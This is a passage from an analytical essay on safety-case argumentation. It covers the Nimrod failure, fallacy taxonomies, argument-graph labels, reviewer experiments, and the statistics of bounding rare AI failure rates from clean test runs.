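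The people who had the relevant knowledge took no part in writing the safety case. According to the Military Aviation Authority, operators at RAF Kinloss, a Nimrod base, didn't know the safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it. A graph might have saved the aircraft if mechanics and aircrew could have read it and added to it, but one that only its authors could open would have made a bad rating look more rigorous. Kelly similarly warned that GSN and CAE diagrams can look impressive enough to make people overconfident.

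### Forty-five fallacies in three arguments

The Nimrod case came under scrutiny because an aircraft had crashed. In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, examined three safety arguments for proposals not yet implemented. These concerned a smaller vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, the storage of radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation, and a single safety case for all European airspace.

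Two reviewers read each argument independently, noted any reasoning that seemed faulty, and then agreed on a joint list. They judged only the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe. They found 29 fallacies in nine pages of GSN about vertical distance, 14 in two pages about European airspace, and two in 22 pages about radioactive waste.

| Kind of fallacy | What goes wrong | Number |
|---|---|---|
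| Using the wrong reasons | The premises don't bear on the claim | 16 |
| Fallacious use of language | The wording is ambiguous | 10 |
| Omission of key evidence | The argument leaves out something it needs | 5 |
| Red herring | Irrelevant material distracts the reader | 5 |
| Hasty inductive generalisation | The claim rests on too few cases | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | The evidence supports a different claim | 3 |
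| Fallacy of composition | The argument treats what is true of the parts as true of the whole | 2 |

One of the GSN diagrams has four premises supporting the claim that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training is valid. Only one of them concerns validity. The others state that someone has specified various parts of the training, which doesn't show that the training is any good. The fallacies of composition are in the airspace case. Its argument is that the whole airspace is safe because each region is, which leaves out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

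The figure of 16 needs some care because all but one of those instances concern a single inference that the argument repeats, and one reviewer stopped recording it after the first few. The tallies also imply that the two reviewers agreed on only eight of the 45 fallacies. In the case about vertical distance, each found two ambiguous passages, with none in common. A single careful reader can therefore miss a great deal, although some of the disagreement probably reflects different standards for what counts as a fallacy.

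### Why a proof checker wouldn't have found them

A **formal fallacy** is a flaw in the form of an argument, so it remains visible even with all the terms replaced by meaningless symbols. Examples include denying the antecedent and using a conclusion as one of its own premises. An **informal fallacy** depends on what the words mean or how the world works, so nobody can detect it from the form alone.

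Graydon illustrates the difference in *Formal Assurance Arguments* with a fictional business called Desert Bank. He gives the programming language Prolog two facts, that Desert Bank is a bank and that a bank is adjacent to a river. He adds a rule that a member of a kind is adjacent to whatever that kind is adjacent to. Prolog then proves that Desert Bank is adjacent to a river. The deduction is valid, and each fact is true in a different sense of "bank". A person sees at once that the word has changed its meaning, but Prolog treats both uses as the same symbol.

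In a survey of proposals to formalise safety arguments, Graydon found that none of the seven kinds of fallacy in Greenwell and colleagues' results is strictly formal. One of the proposals had cited those results as a reason to use formal logic. A proof checker prevents invalid deductions, but if an author adds a bad inference as a rule, the checker will accept deductions that use it. Graydon's example is a rule that software meets its deadlines if someone has reviewed the code and it has passed its unit tests.

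Three arguments are a small sample, so formal fallacies may be common elsewhere. But the reviewers took their descriptions of fallacies from a textbook that also covers formal ones, so they could have named any they noticed. They left formal fallacies out of their own list of 33 for safety engineers because a machine can check a purely deductive argument. They also omitted some fallacies that occur in refutations because refutations seldom appear in safety cases, though a case that records objections and replies would contain many refutations.

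Graydon's criticism also applies to argument graphs, but with less force. Labels are computed to work out what follows from an objection, and a person still has to notice the fallacy. Once a reviewer has noticed that three of the four premises about training are irrelevant, they can undercut that step, and the labels then show which higher claims lose support.

Even people find some of these judgements difficult. Graydon observes that a householder who sees no car in her garage can reasonably conclude that there isn't one, even though her argument resembles the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Whether her conclusion is justified depends on how well she searched. An inability argument has the same form, since it infers that a model can't do something from the fact that testers never saw it happen. One of Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers flagged an argument of this type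 in the radioactive waste case, but both later agreed that it was sound.

### A wider list of defeaters

The four false statements about the Nimrod weren't fallacies, since someone could reason correctly from them. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) therefore classified a broader range of reasons to doubt a safety case, called defeaters. They searched for papers from 2004 to 2024 and found many that contained part of a safety case but no defeaters. They were left with six safety arguments from ten papers, including some that their own team had written for small drones.

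Two of the researchers independently used open coding, giving each distinct defeater a descriptive label. They then compared labels, merged those that overlapped and grouped the remaining labels into seven categories. The examples in the table all concern drones.

| Category | Example of a defeater |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | Two one-minute flights don't show that the battery will last for eight minutes |
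| Contextual | The wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery |
| Evidence validity | The tests that set the maximum wind speed didn't include turbulence |
| Requirements engineering | The stated radio range doesn't say whether it allows for trees and buildings |
| Structural | A short circuit damages the transmitter and there is no backup |
| Adversarial | Someone jams the radio link on purpose |
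| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon makes the drone misidentify obstacles |

Most of the Nimrod's problems fit in this list. The statement about when the duct was in use would be contextual, the leak rate would concern evidence validity, and the valve just ahead of the hot duct would be structural. The list has no obvious place for a hazard left open, or for an adviser who signed off reports without reading them, because it classifies reasons to doubt a claim, and these two were failures in how people carried out the review.

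The sample is small for a list of "real-world" defeaters, and Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. They haven't tested whether reviewers find more problems when they use the list. They also sort logical fallacies into three groups (relevance, acceptability and sufficiency) that Greenwell and colleagues had tried and dropped. Greenwell and colleagues complained that reviewers have to know which fallacy they are looking at before the groups are useful, which is a real drawback for a checklist.

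### Which failures a graph reveals

The next table applies grounded semantics to the failures described above, using the "not established" encoding. "Unaided" means that computing the labels is enough to reveal the problem. "Once someone adds the attack" means that a person must first think of the objection, and the labels then show what it affects. "Cannot show it" means that the graph looks the same whether or not the problem exists.

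| Type of failure | Example | Does the graph flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim with no support | The open hazards at the Nimrod handover | Unaided |
| Recorded objection without an answer | The complaint that the cyberattack tests were too short | Unaided |
| Claims that support only each other | A circular argument | Unaided |
| Missing hazard | Fuel overflow during refuelling | Once someone adds the attack |
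| Reasons that don't support the claim | The flight crews' training | Once someone adds the attack |
| Generalising from too few cases | The drone's battery | Once someone adds the attack |
| Ignoring interactions between parts | Handing aircraft over between regions | Once someone adds the attack |
| Ambiguous wording | Desert Bank | Cannot show it |
| False evidence that nobody has checked | The Nimrod's fire suppression system | Cannot show it |
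| Reviewers who don't read the case | QinetiQ's approval | Cannot show it |

The boundary between the last two verdicts isn't sharp. Anyone who discovers that a piece of evidence is false can undermine it in the usual way, but the graph gives reviewers no reason to check, because a false report occupies the same place as a true one. When a hazard is missing, reviewers can at least question the premise "the list of hazards is complete", if the author has written it down. Ambiguity is harder to represent, since a claim with two meanings gets only one label. Until someone rewrites the claim, reviewers may accept it in one sense on evidence that supports only the other.

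By this count, a graph would have flagged at most five of the 45 fallacies without a critic's help, all of them omissions of key evidence. Even five is an overestimate, because the encoding would miss an omission in a step that has some support. The radioactive waste case gives no evidence for its claim that it treats uncertainty conservatively, so the encoding would flag that claim. But the same case also relies on a panel of experts to choose which scenarios to consider, without listing the scenarios they rejected or their reasons. The panel counts as support, so a critic would have to point out the omission. Another 30 fallacies would need someone to add an attack, and the labels couldn't show the ten ambiguities at all.

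These proportions suggest that a reviewer's main work is still to read the argument and check it against the system. Haddon-Cave cited a former railway inspector, Major Holden, who had complained that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Auditors could easily repeat this mistake with a graph by checking only that every objection has a reply.

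### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the trouble with safety cases starts with their purpose. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Writing an argument for a fixed conclusion invites confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this among her main criticisms, along with the practice of assembling the argument only after the engineers have finished the design. It notes that both criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's complaint that safety cases tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the Nimrod to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe instead of making it safe.

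In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on the System Safety Mailing List, Andrew Rae reported Leveson's suggestion that a safety case also draws the regulator into the mindset of the people who present it. Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias is so serious, it doesn't affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the American regulator's behalf. His question is fair, but he offered no evidence for its assumption that those engineers are free of the bias.

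Researchers who favour safety cases concede part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they regard the risk of confirmation bias as credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that earlier research found it "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce a safety case without this bias.

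The usual reply to Leveson's objection is that authors should record defeaters. Gohar and colleagues quote Rushby's suggestion that a systematic search for plausible defeaters "may be an effective way" to test a case and counteract the bias. In principle this answers the objection, because a team that must list reasons its system might be dangerous is no longer collecting only reasons it is safe. But Gohar and colleagues warn that in practice the search for defeaters is prone to the same bias. A team that believes its aircraft is "safe anyway" will probably think of objections it can answer.

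The Nimrod case shows that recording doubts isn't enough either. BAE Systems' list of open hazards amounted to a list of unanswered objections, and the ministry's team disposed of H73 by giving it a rating. A graph would at least have required an argument for that rating, which a mechanic or aircrew member could then have attacked. Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to write its safety cases in-house and rename them "Risk Cases". Greenblatt later expressed a similar preference for risk reports in AI. A new name might encourage authors to look for danger, but giving objectors access to the case seems more important. For an AI model, those objectors should include the engineers who ran the tests, since they are most likely to know that half the connections dropped.

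## Whether formal acceptability helps reviewers find gaps

An argument graph is worth the effort only if reviewers who use one find more faults in a safety case, or find them faster. A team that adopts argument graphs starts drawing the case as a diagram, writing objections into it, and computing which claims can still be accepted, all at the same time. Any of these could help without the others. If a team finds twenty new problems after it starts recording objections, that is no evidence for grounded semantics unless someone also used it to compute which claims can be accepted.

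### Twenty proposals without evidence

In 2015, Graydon searched four digital libraries for proposals to formalise safety and security arguments. He selected 72 papers by title and abstract and kept twenty after reading them. Some formalised only the grammar of a notation, such as which GSN shapes may connect to which. Eleven proposed putting all or part of an argument's content into symbolic, deductive logic. Six claimed or implied that a machine check would justify more confidence in the conclusions. None of the twenty gave substantial evidence of a benefit, or even that the errors such a check could catch are common. Only Rushby acknowledged that the benefit was a hypothesis that needed experimental testing.

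One researcher selected all the papers and looked at only the first sixty results of long searches, so he may have missed some. The survey is also mostly about deductive proof. The proposal closest to Dung's theory came from Tolchinsky and colleagues, who used nonmonotonic logic and dialogue games to help people make safety-critical decisions, such as whether to transplant a particular organ into a particular patient. They didn't connect this work with safety cases. The survey therefore provides little evidence about whether grounded labels are useful, but anyone who recommends them for safety reviews should have to meet the same standard of evidence.

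The main drawback that worries Graydon is that formal logic excludes some readers. Software engineers learn it at university, but managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may not. If these readers misunderstand the argument and make more mistakes than the logic prevents, the system becomes less safe. Labels should cause less trouble because anyone can see a cross on a claim, though understanding why it is there takes more training.

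Graydon proposed five experiments.

| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Whether software saves reviewers work on formal fallacies | One group looks for informal fallacies only and another for both kinds. Compare their times and count the formal fallacies that people miss |
| The effort of formalising | Time volunteers as they translate an argument into logic |
| The loss of readers | Compare reading speed and comprehension for formal and informal versions, using people from the professions that would read the case |
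| Errors in filling in argument templates | Compare defect rates with and without a tool that checks the entries |
| Judgements of whether evidence is good enough | Compare how long assessors take and how closely they agree |

The last experiment measures agreement because nobody is likely to know the right answer. If assessors reach very different judgements, at least some of them must be wrong, though close agreement wouldn't prove them right.

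Few practitioners seem to have adopted formal methods since then. Diemert interviewed 19 people who work on assurance cases, and ten answered follow-up questions by email. At most two of the ten had used formal methods to assess a case, although four thought such methods might be useful.

### Does a diagram help?

Practitioners generally like structured arguments. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts, who generally found safety cases useful for communicating safety arguments. Seventeen of Diemert's interviewees had used a structured notation such as GSN. Four had criticisms, including that details of the notation distract from the argument. Interviews like these show what people find helpful, but a clear diagram may also make a bad argument more persuasive.

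*Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) reports an experiment on the effect of diagrams, with 98 master's students in Belgrade. After a short tutorial, the students considered sixteen small disputes, each with two to four arguments. Everyone read the arguments as text, and 57 of the students also saw a graph of the attacks. The students rated the strength of each argument from 1 to 4, and the researchers checked the ratings against five principles from argumentation theory.

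| Principle | What it requires | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Adding unrelated arguments doesn't change how the others rank | 73% | 89% |
| Anonymity within a dispute | Arguments in matching positions get the same rating | 72% | 91% |
| Anonymity between disputes | Disputes with the same graph get the same ratings | 25% | 64% |
| Void precedence | An argument with no attackers rates higher than one with attackers | 47% | 73% |
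| Maximality | An argument with no attackers gets the top rating | 39% | 57% |

The graph group did better on all 44 test items, and the difference was statistically significant on 27 of them. The largest gain was in treating disputes with the same structure alike. This could help reviewers of safety cases, which often repeat one pattern of reasoning for every hazard.

But the scores measure agreement with principles, some of which conflict with Dung's labels. In one dispute, John wants tennis matches to end when a player wins three sets, and Pierre wants them to end after two. Gerhard objects that three sets would leave the players exhausted. Nobody attacks Gerhard's argument, so grounded semantics labels John's out and the other two in. But void precedence requires students to rate Gerhard's argument above Pierre's, because John's attacks Pierre's. A student who rated Gerhard's and Pierre's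 arguments equally, in line with the labels, would have lost the point. The experiment is therefore evidence that graphs make people more consistent, but it has little bearing on whether labels help.

*Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation* (Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered follow-up with 1,048 people in the UK and the US, which found no benefit from showing the graph. Each participant saw a single dispute with three arguments and no tutorial, and took 100 seconds on average to finish the whole questionnaire. The researchers suggest that people may need instruction before they can understand a graph.

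Later work supports that explanation. According to *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026), a brief tutorial significantly improved people's performance on several principles. Graphs again helped with the older principles, but not with two new ones, including reinstatement. When participants had no graph, drawing one themselves also helped. These results suggest that a safety team should train reviewers before giving them an argument graph, and could ask them to sketch the part of the argument they are checking before they see the developer's version.

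None of these experiments measured whether people found faults, and the largest graphs had only a few arguments. A 300-node diagram may help less, or help more because nobody can keep that many connections in mind.

### Does writing down objections help?

All 19 of Diemert's interviewees had used peer review, and one said their organisation put "probably more store than I'm comfortable with" in it. Twelve had also used defeaters. One said a team's first attempt at eliminative argumentation revealed "something like 25 problems that we had not seen previously".

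This is the most direct evidence from these interviews that looking for objections reveals gaps, but it is only one person's recollection. The team also went through the case again with a new purpose, as well as changing its notation, and a second ordinary review might have found some of the same problems. A fair comparison would give another team the same extra time to review the case in the usual way.

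The interviewees also described three difficulties. They didn't know when to stop looking for defeaters, since the search has no natural end. They were often unsure whether to write a concern as a defeater or as a positive claim. They also disagreed about whether to leave resolved defeaters in the case, because readers who don't know the method might take them as signs of trouble.

An argument graph helps most with the disagreement over resolved defeaters. The objection stays in the graph, labelled "out", next to the reply that defeated it, and becomes active again if the reply fails. Deleting the objection would make the case look tidier but would lose its link to the reply. A graph doesn't help reviewers decide when to stop searching for gaps.

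Researchers have also tried to structure the review itself. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) point out in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that people review safety arguments by hand, which requires expensive expertise. A group at the University of York built a prototype for conducting reviews as dialogues, in which some people propose parts of an argument and others question them. User evaluations suggested that the approach was useful. However, requiring people to question every claim doesn't ensure that they ask good questions.

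Formal analysis can supply some of the questions reviewers ask. *Informing Assurance Case Review Through a Formal Interpretation of GSN Core Logic* (Bandur and McDermid, 2015) formalises part of GSN to work out what must be true for an argument to be internally consistent, then turns these conditions into questions to which a reviewer must be able to answer "yes". Reviewers can use the questions without reading any logic, which avoids one of the drawbacks that concern Graydon. Deriving questions might be a better use of formal methods than computing a verdict, though only a trial with reviewers could show whether the questions lead them to faults they would otherwise miss.

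### Do people's judgements match the labels?

If people already reach the same conclusions as a semantics, software that computes labels will save them some time but rarely change their minds. If they reach different conclusions, the labels might help them correct mistakes, or the people might be right and the semantics might be missing something.

#### Trust only partly recovers

The simplest test of reinstatement uses three arguments, in which C attacks B and B attacks A. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan et al., 2010) compared people's ratings of A before B appeared, after B appeared, and after C appeared. It found that reinstatement is psychologically plausible but that A's rating doesn't fully recover.

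In the dispute over the model's low test score, A went back to "in" after each successful reply. A reviewer who had followed that dispute would probably trust A less than at the start. That could be sensible, since a reply may be wrong. But an argument that has survived an objection has passed a test that an unexamined argument hasn't faced. Reviewers can't tell from the label alone which consideration matters more, so software should show the defeated objections and the replies next to the label.

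#### The argument about rain

Petrović and colleagues found much weaker support for reinstatement. One of their two disputes went roughly like this:

- **A**: It's not going to rain today.
- **B**: Look at all these clouds. It will rain.
- **C**: Those are cumulus clouds, which don't produce rain.

Participants rated each argument from 1 to 5. The researchers counted an answer as consistent with reinstatement if the person rated A above B and C at least as high as A. In the four experimental groups, only 10.3% to 16.5% of people answered this way. Among those who saw the rain dispute without a graph, the average ratings were 2.30 for A, 3.16 for B and 4.14 for C, so the defeated objection (B) scored clearly higher than the claim it attacked (A).

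Two explanations are possible, and they have opposite implications for labels. People may see that C weakens B but not carry the effect through to A, in which case computed labels would supply a step that reviewers miss. Or people may have rated A poorly because it is asserted without any support. The "not established" encoding would also reject A for that reason. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and a better test would give A some evidence of its own.

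The other dispute used a claim that many people find appealing. Argument A was that it makes no difference whether you drink natural or lab-produced water, B was that natural things are healthier, and C was that the two kinds of water are chemically identical. C was unattacked in both disputes, but without a graph its average rating was 3.67 here and 4.14 in the rain dispute. Showing the graph didn't remove the difference. A team that wants its model to be safe might likewise underrate a good objection. However, there was only one dispute of each kind, so something else about the water arguments could explain the result.

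#### Larger graphs and undecided disputes

Cramer and Guillaume (2019) used twelve graphs with three to eight arguments each, most of them more complex than the graphs in earlier studies. Participants saw both the graph and the arguments in ordinary language, all set in one fictional scenario. The two best predictors of their judgements were grounded semantics and CF2, which handles cycles differently. Some participants followed a simple strategy that grounded semantics predicted very well. People can therefore apply something like the grounded procedure themselves when they can see the graph and it is small, so labels probably help most in graphs too large to work through by eye.

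The results conflict on floating acceptance, in which two rival explanations each defeat the same objection. Rahwan and colleagues found that two such explanations restored trust about as much as a single uncontested reply did, which favours preferred semantics over grounded. In the example of the alarming test score, many reviewers would therefore accept the developer's claim, which grounded semantics leaves undecided. The undecided label is useful here because it may differ from what reviewers are inclined to conclude.

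#### What reviewers know that the graph leaves out

Vesic and colleagues found that even many of the students who saw a graph refused to give an unattacked argument the top rating. They cite Polberg and Hunter's (2018) observation that "people use their own personal knowledge in order to make judgments". A participant who doubts a statement will rate it lower, even if no one in the dispute has attacked it.

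This counts as a departure from the principle in a psychology experiment, but it is a reviewer's job in a safety review. The label "in" depends on the assumption that every relevant objection is already in the graph. A reviewer who disagrees with a label should therefore try to add the reason as a new argument and recompute the labels. If the engineer who saw the connections drop did this, the label of C1 would change. If a reviewer can't find a reason, the label may have exposed the reviewer's own bias.

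Labels could also have the opposite effect. Thirteen of Diemert's 19 interviewees had a negative view of methods that express confidence as a number. Some feared that non-experts would trust the number without considering the argument behind it, or that a few numbers would lose too much information. Both objections also apply to labels, although labels avoid false precision. "In" is an even shorter summary than a number, and a busy manager could easily read it as "checked".

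### A trial that would isolate the labels

None of these experiments shows whether labels help someone review a safety case. A trial could answer this by changing one thing at a time. Reviewers would receive one of four versions of the same case:

| Version | What reviewers see |
|---|---|
| Text | The case in prose |
| Diagram | The case in GSN |
| Objections | The diagram, with recorded objections and replies |
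| Labels | The same diagram, objections and replies, with grounded labels |

Comparing the "Objections" and "Labels" versions shows the effect of computing acceptability. If there aren't enough reviewers for all four versions, the organisers should run only these two. Both should use colour. Otherwise the labels might seem to help merely because they draw attention to disputed parts of the diagram. In the "Objections" version, colour could mark every element that someone has challenged.

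All reviewers should get the same tutorial, because instruction seems to matter a lot. They should also come from the professions that review real safety cases, as Graydon recommends for his reading experiment.

#### Which gaps to plant

The organisers would add known faults to a realistic case. These should include some faults that the labels reveal and some that they don't.

| Planted gap | What the labels show |
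|---|---|
| Someone has defeated the only reply to an objection, several levels below the top claim | The top claim is out |
| Two claims support only each other | Both are undecided |
| A test report describes an earlier version of the model | The evidence is in |
| The reasons for a claim concern something else | The claim is in |
| "Serious harm" changes meaning halfway up the argument | Both claims are in |

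Reviewers with labels will almost certainly find more faults of the first two kinds, because the software marks the affected claims. A trial that counted only those faults would mostly test whether reviewers can read the display, so the main measure should be how many of the other faults they find. Labels might increase that number, because reviewers could use the time they save on tracing connections to read the evidence. Labels might also reduce it if reviewers skip anything labelled "in".

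The organisers should also make a few of the attacks wrong. For example, they could draw an attack in both directions when it should run only one way, so that a claim is labelled "undecided" when it should be "out". Real graphs will contain such mistakes, and it matters whether reviewers notice them or defer to the software.

#### How many reviewers

Reviewers differ greatly in skill, as the two who read Greenwell and colleagues' safety arguments did. Each person should therefore review two cases, one with labels and one without. Half of them should start with labels, and each case should appear equally often in both versions. Suppose each case contains k planted faults that the labels don't reveal, and reviewers find a share p₁ of them without labels and p₂ with labels. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of reviewers needed is roughly

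n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / [k × (p₂ − p₁)²]

With ten such faults per case, detecting an improvement from 40% to 50% takes about 39 reviewers, and detecting one from 40% to 60% takes about ten. These are minimums, because the formula assumes that labels help everyone equally and that finding one fault doesn't affect the chance of finding another. If each person reviewed only one case and reviewers' underlying detection rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, detecting the smaller improvement would take more than 140 people.

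Recruiting 39 practitioners would be difficult but possible. Diemert invited 29 people from his own professional contacts and interviewed 19, and a trial would take much more of each participant's time than an interview. Language models could help test the materials beforehand but couldn't replace the human reviewers, because agreement among the models that graded GSN cases in *LLMs as Judges* was mostly no better than chance.

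#### Detection, false alarms and time

A reviewer who objects to every step will find every planted fault, so the trial must also count false alarms. Real cases also contain faults that nobody planted, so a panel should judge any objection that doesn't match a planted fault, without knowing which version the reviewer saw. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound steps that the reviewer challenged.

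A standard way to combine the two rates is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Suppose reviewers without labels find 50% of the faults and wrongly challenge 10% of the sound steps, which gives d′ = 1.28. With labels, they find 60% but wrongly challenge 20%, so d′ falls to 1.09. They have found more faults by becoming more suspicious, and are slightly worse at telling good steps from bad ones. A company might still prefer this before a dangerous release, because a false alarm costs some staff time and a missed fault could cost much more.

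The organisers should record how long each review takes and how long the graph took to build. Thirteen of Diemert's interviewees named extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence. Saving a reviewer an hour gains little if someone spent two days deciding which attacks to draw, unless the team reuses the graph each time the model or evidence changes.

Reviewers in the trial should also give a verdict on the top claim, and some of the cases should have a top claim that deserves acceptance. If reviewers who see labels reach better verdicts but find no more of the hidden faults, teams should use labels to trace the effects of known objections and continue to rely on people to find new ones. If reviewers who see labels miss more of the hidden faults, teams should hide the labels until each reviewer has submitted a list of objections.

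## Why probabilistic evidence resists accept-or-reject verdicts

A reviewer can read every label correctly and still misjudge the risk, because the label "in" covers both nearly certain claims and those that are only probable. Suppose a developer gives a coding agent 300 tasks in which it could wrongly delete a customer's data, and it never does. This is good evidence that the agent rarely makes this mistake, but it leaves some doubt, and a label can't show how much.

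### Small doubts add up

Suppose a safety claim needs twenty premises, each with a probability of 0.99, and the team accepts any premise above 0.95. All twenty pass, so the "not established" encoding labels the safety claim "in" too. But if the premises are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, which is below the team's threshold. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, and the labels would be the same throughout that range.

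Confidence can fall much further in real cases. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a claim that rests on four others, each with a confidence of 0.99, so confidence in the claim is about 0.96. If each supporting claim rests on four more in the same way, confidence in the top claim falls to 0.85 with two levels, 0.52 with three and 0.07 with four. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* works backwards from a target of 95% for its example claim about taking a model offline within seven days. That part of the case has seven components, so each needs a confidence of about 99.3%.

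A longer argument can be stronger than a shorter one. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that small steps are often easier to justify than the leap they replace. Two steps at 0.99 give 0.98, compared with 0.90 for a single leap.

#### The lottery paradox

Philosophers call this problem the lottery paradox. Prakken, in *Rethinking the Rationality Postulates for Argumentation-Based Inference*, describes a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize. It seems rational to accept that any given ticket will lose. But anyone who accepts this for each ticket, along with whatever follows deductively, must accept that every ticket will lose, although one is certain to win. Prakken also gives an engineering example, in which we can accept that any given part of a complex machine won't malfunction while knowing that some part eventually will.

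ASPIC+ has this problem because of one of its rationality postulates. If a strict rule leads from the twenty premises to the safety claim, anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the claim, even though it may be less probable than any of them.

Philosophers have proposed several solutions to the lottery paradox. John Pollock kept the postulate and denied that it is rational to accept that any particular ticket will lose. The same approach would rule out most premises in a safety case. Henry Kyburg accepted the statement about each ticket but refused to combine them, which would leave a safety case with twenty accepted premises and no conclusion. David Makinson allowed combining a moderate number of them.

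Prakken builds a version of ASPIC+ for the middle position. It lets arguments rebut the conclusion of a strict rule if the rule combines two or more fallible arguments. Under one illustrative ranking, the statement that every ticket in a given set will lose is in every preferred extension if the set has fewer than 200,000 tickets, and in none if it has more than 800,000. Prakken leaves open how to choose such a ranking in a principled way.

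This version wouldn't help with the twenty premises. In the lottery, the counter-argument rests on the certainty that one ticket wins. Nobody knows that at least one of the twenty premises is false, so no argument rebuts the safety claim, and it remains accepted, with a probability of 0.82.

### How many clean trials are enough?

If the coding agent deleted data in 1% of tasks, it would complete 300 independent tasks without a deletion only 4.9% of the time. After 300 clean tasks, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, meaning that the method gives too low a bound at most 5% of the time. Bounding the rate below x with the same confidence takes at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − x) clean trials, or roughly 3/x. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the figures as 299 trials for a rate of 1% and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000.

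| True rate of deletions | Chance of 300 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% |

The 300 trials therefore support the claim that the rate is below 1%. They barely support the claim that it is below 1 in 10,000, the target in the RobotCorp case, because an agent with ten times that rate would still pass all 300 trials about three times in four. No number of clean trials can show that the agent never deletes data.

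The data don't determine where to set the threshold for acceptance. At the 95% confidence standard, 298 trials without a failure are just too few to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, while 299 are enough. In an argumentation graph, that one extra trial could change the label of every claim that depends on this one.

Kaur derives the threshold from how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a rate of 0.5% would be acceptable and 1% would not, and the developer considers the two equally likely before testing. The 300 clean trials are about 4.5 times as likely at the lower rate, so the probability that the rate is 1% falls from 50% to 18%. Under Kaur's rule, the developer should release the agent only if an unsafe release would be at most 4.5 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If it would be a hundred times as bad, the developer needs 915 clean trials. If both rates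 were also a hundred times lower, the developer would need 92,097.

The same 300 trials can thus meet the usual 95% standard and still be too weak for a cautious decision. Kaur argues that many safety benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### Weak counter-evidence

Suppose the agent deletes data in one of the 300 tasks after all. The next table shows how the evidence changes as deletions accumulate.

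| Deletions in 300 tasks | Upper bound on the rate, at 95% confidence | How many times likelier the result is at 0.5% than at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.6 |

One deletion weakens the case for a low rate without reversing it, but an argument graph has no label for a weakened claim. In ASPIC+, the deletion would give critics a rebuttal of the claim that the rate is below 1%. Depending on how reviewers rank the rebuttal against the original argument, the claim either remains accepted, with no record that its support has weakened, or loses its acceptance.

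A better response is to weaken the claim or run more trials. A test plan that allows one deletion needs 473 trials to support the 1% bound, compared with 299 for a plan that allows none. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) likewise finds that one more failure significantly raises the number of trials needed for self-driving cars.

Labels work well when the claim is absolute. If the developer had claimed that the agent never deletes data, a single confirmed deletion would refute it.

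### Objections with a shared cause

Suppose one contractor wrote both the 300 tasks and the program that checks for deletions. One reviewer objects that the tasks are too easy, and another objects that the checker misses some deletions. Each objection has a 10% chance of being right. If the objections are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 19%. If both are right exactly when the contractor misunderstood the database, it is 10%. The graph has the same two attacks in both cases.

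The mistake is more dangerous when safeguards back each other up. Suppose two safeguards each fail in 10% of attempts, and either one is enough to prevent harm. If they fail independently, both fail in 1% of attempts. If a common fault disables both in 5% of attempts and their other failures are independent, both fail in about 5.3%. The encoding for alternative support gives the same labels in both cases.

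Such dependence is easy to overlook because the claims can be logically separate. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of software that keeps tasks from interfering with each other in time and in memory, where the same operating system enforces both. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that detecting a novel attack, revising the safety case and taking the model offline may all depend on the same budget and staff.

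A shared premise, like the one suggested for the proxy tests in the RobotCorp case, can represent a known common cause. But the graph can't show that two claims are only partly dependent, and it omits unknown causes.

### Why AI tests are harder to interpret

The 1% bound assumes that the 300 tasks are independent, but test authors often write many variations on a few templates. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations and ρ = 0.1, the 300 tasks provide about as much evidence as 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.3%. The developer can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because every result is the same.

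Published figures don't always contain enough information for such a correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, but a user normally gets one, and the card doesn't give the rate per response.

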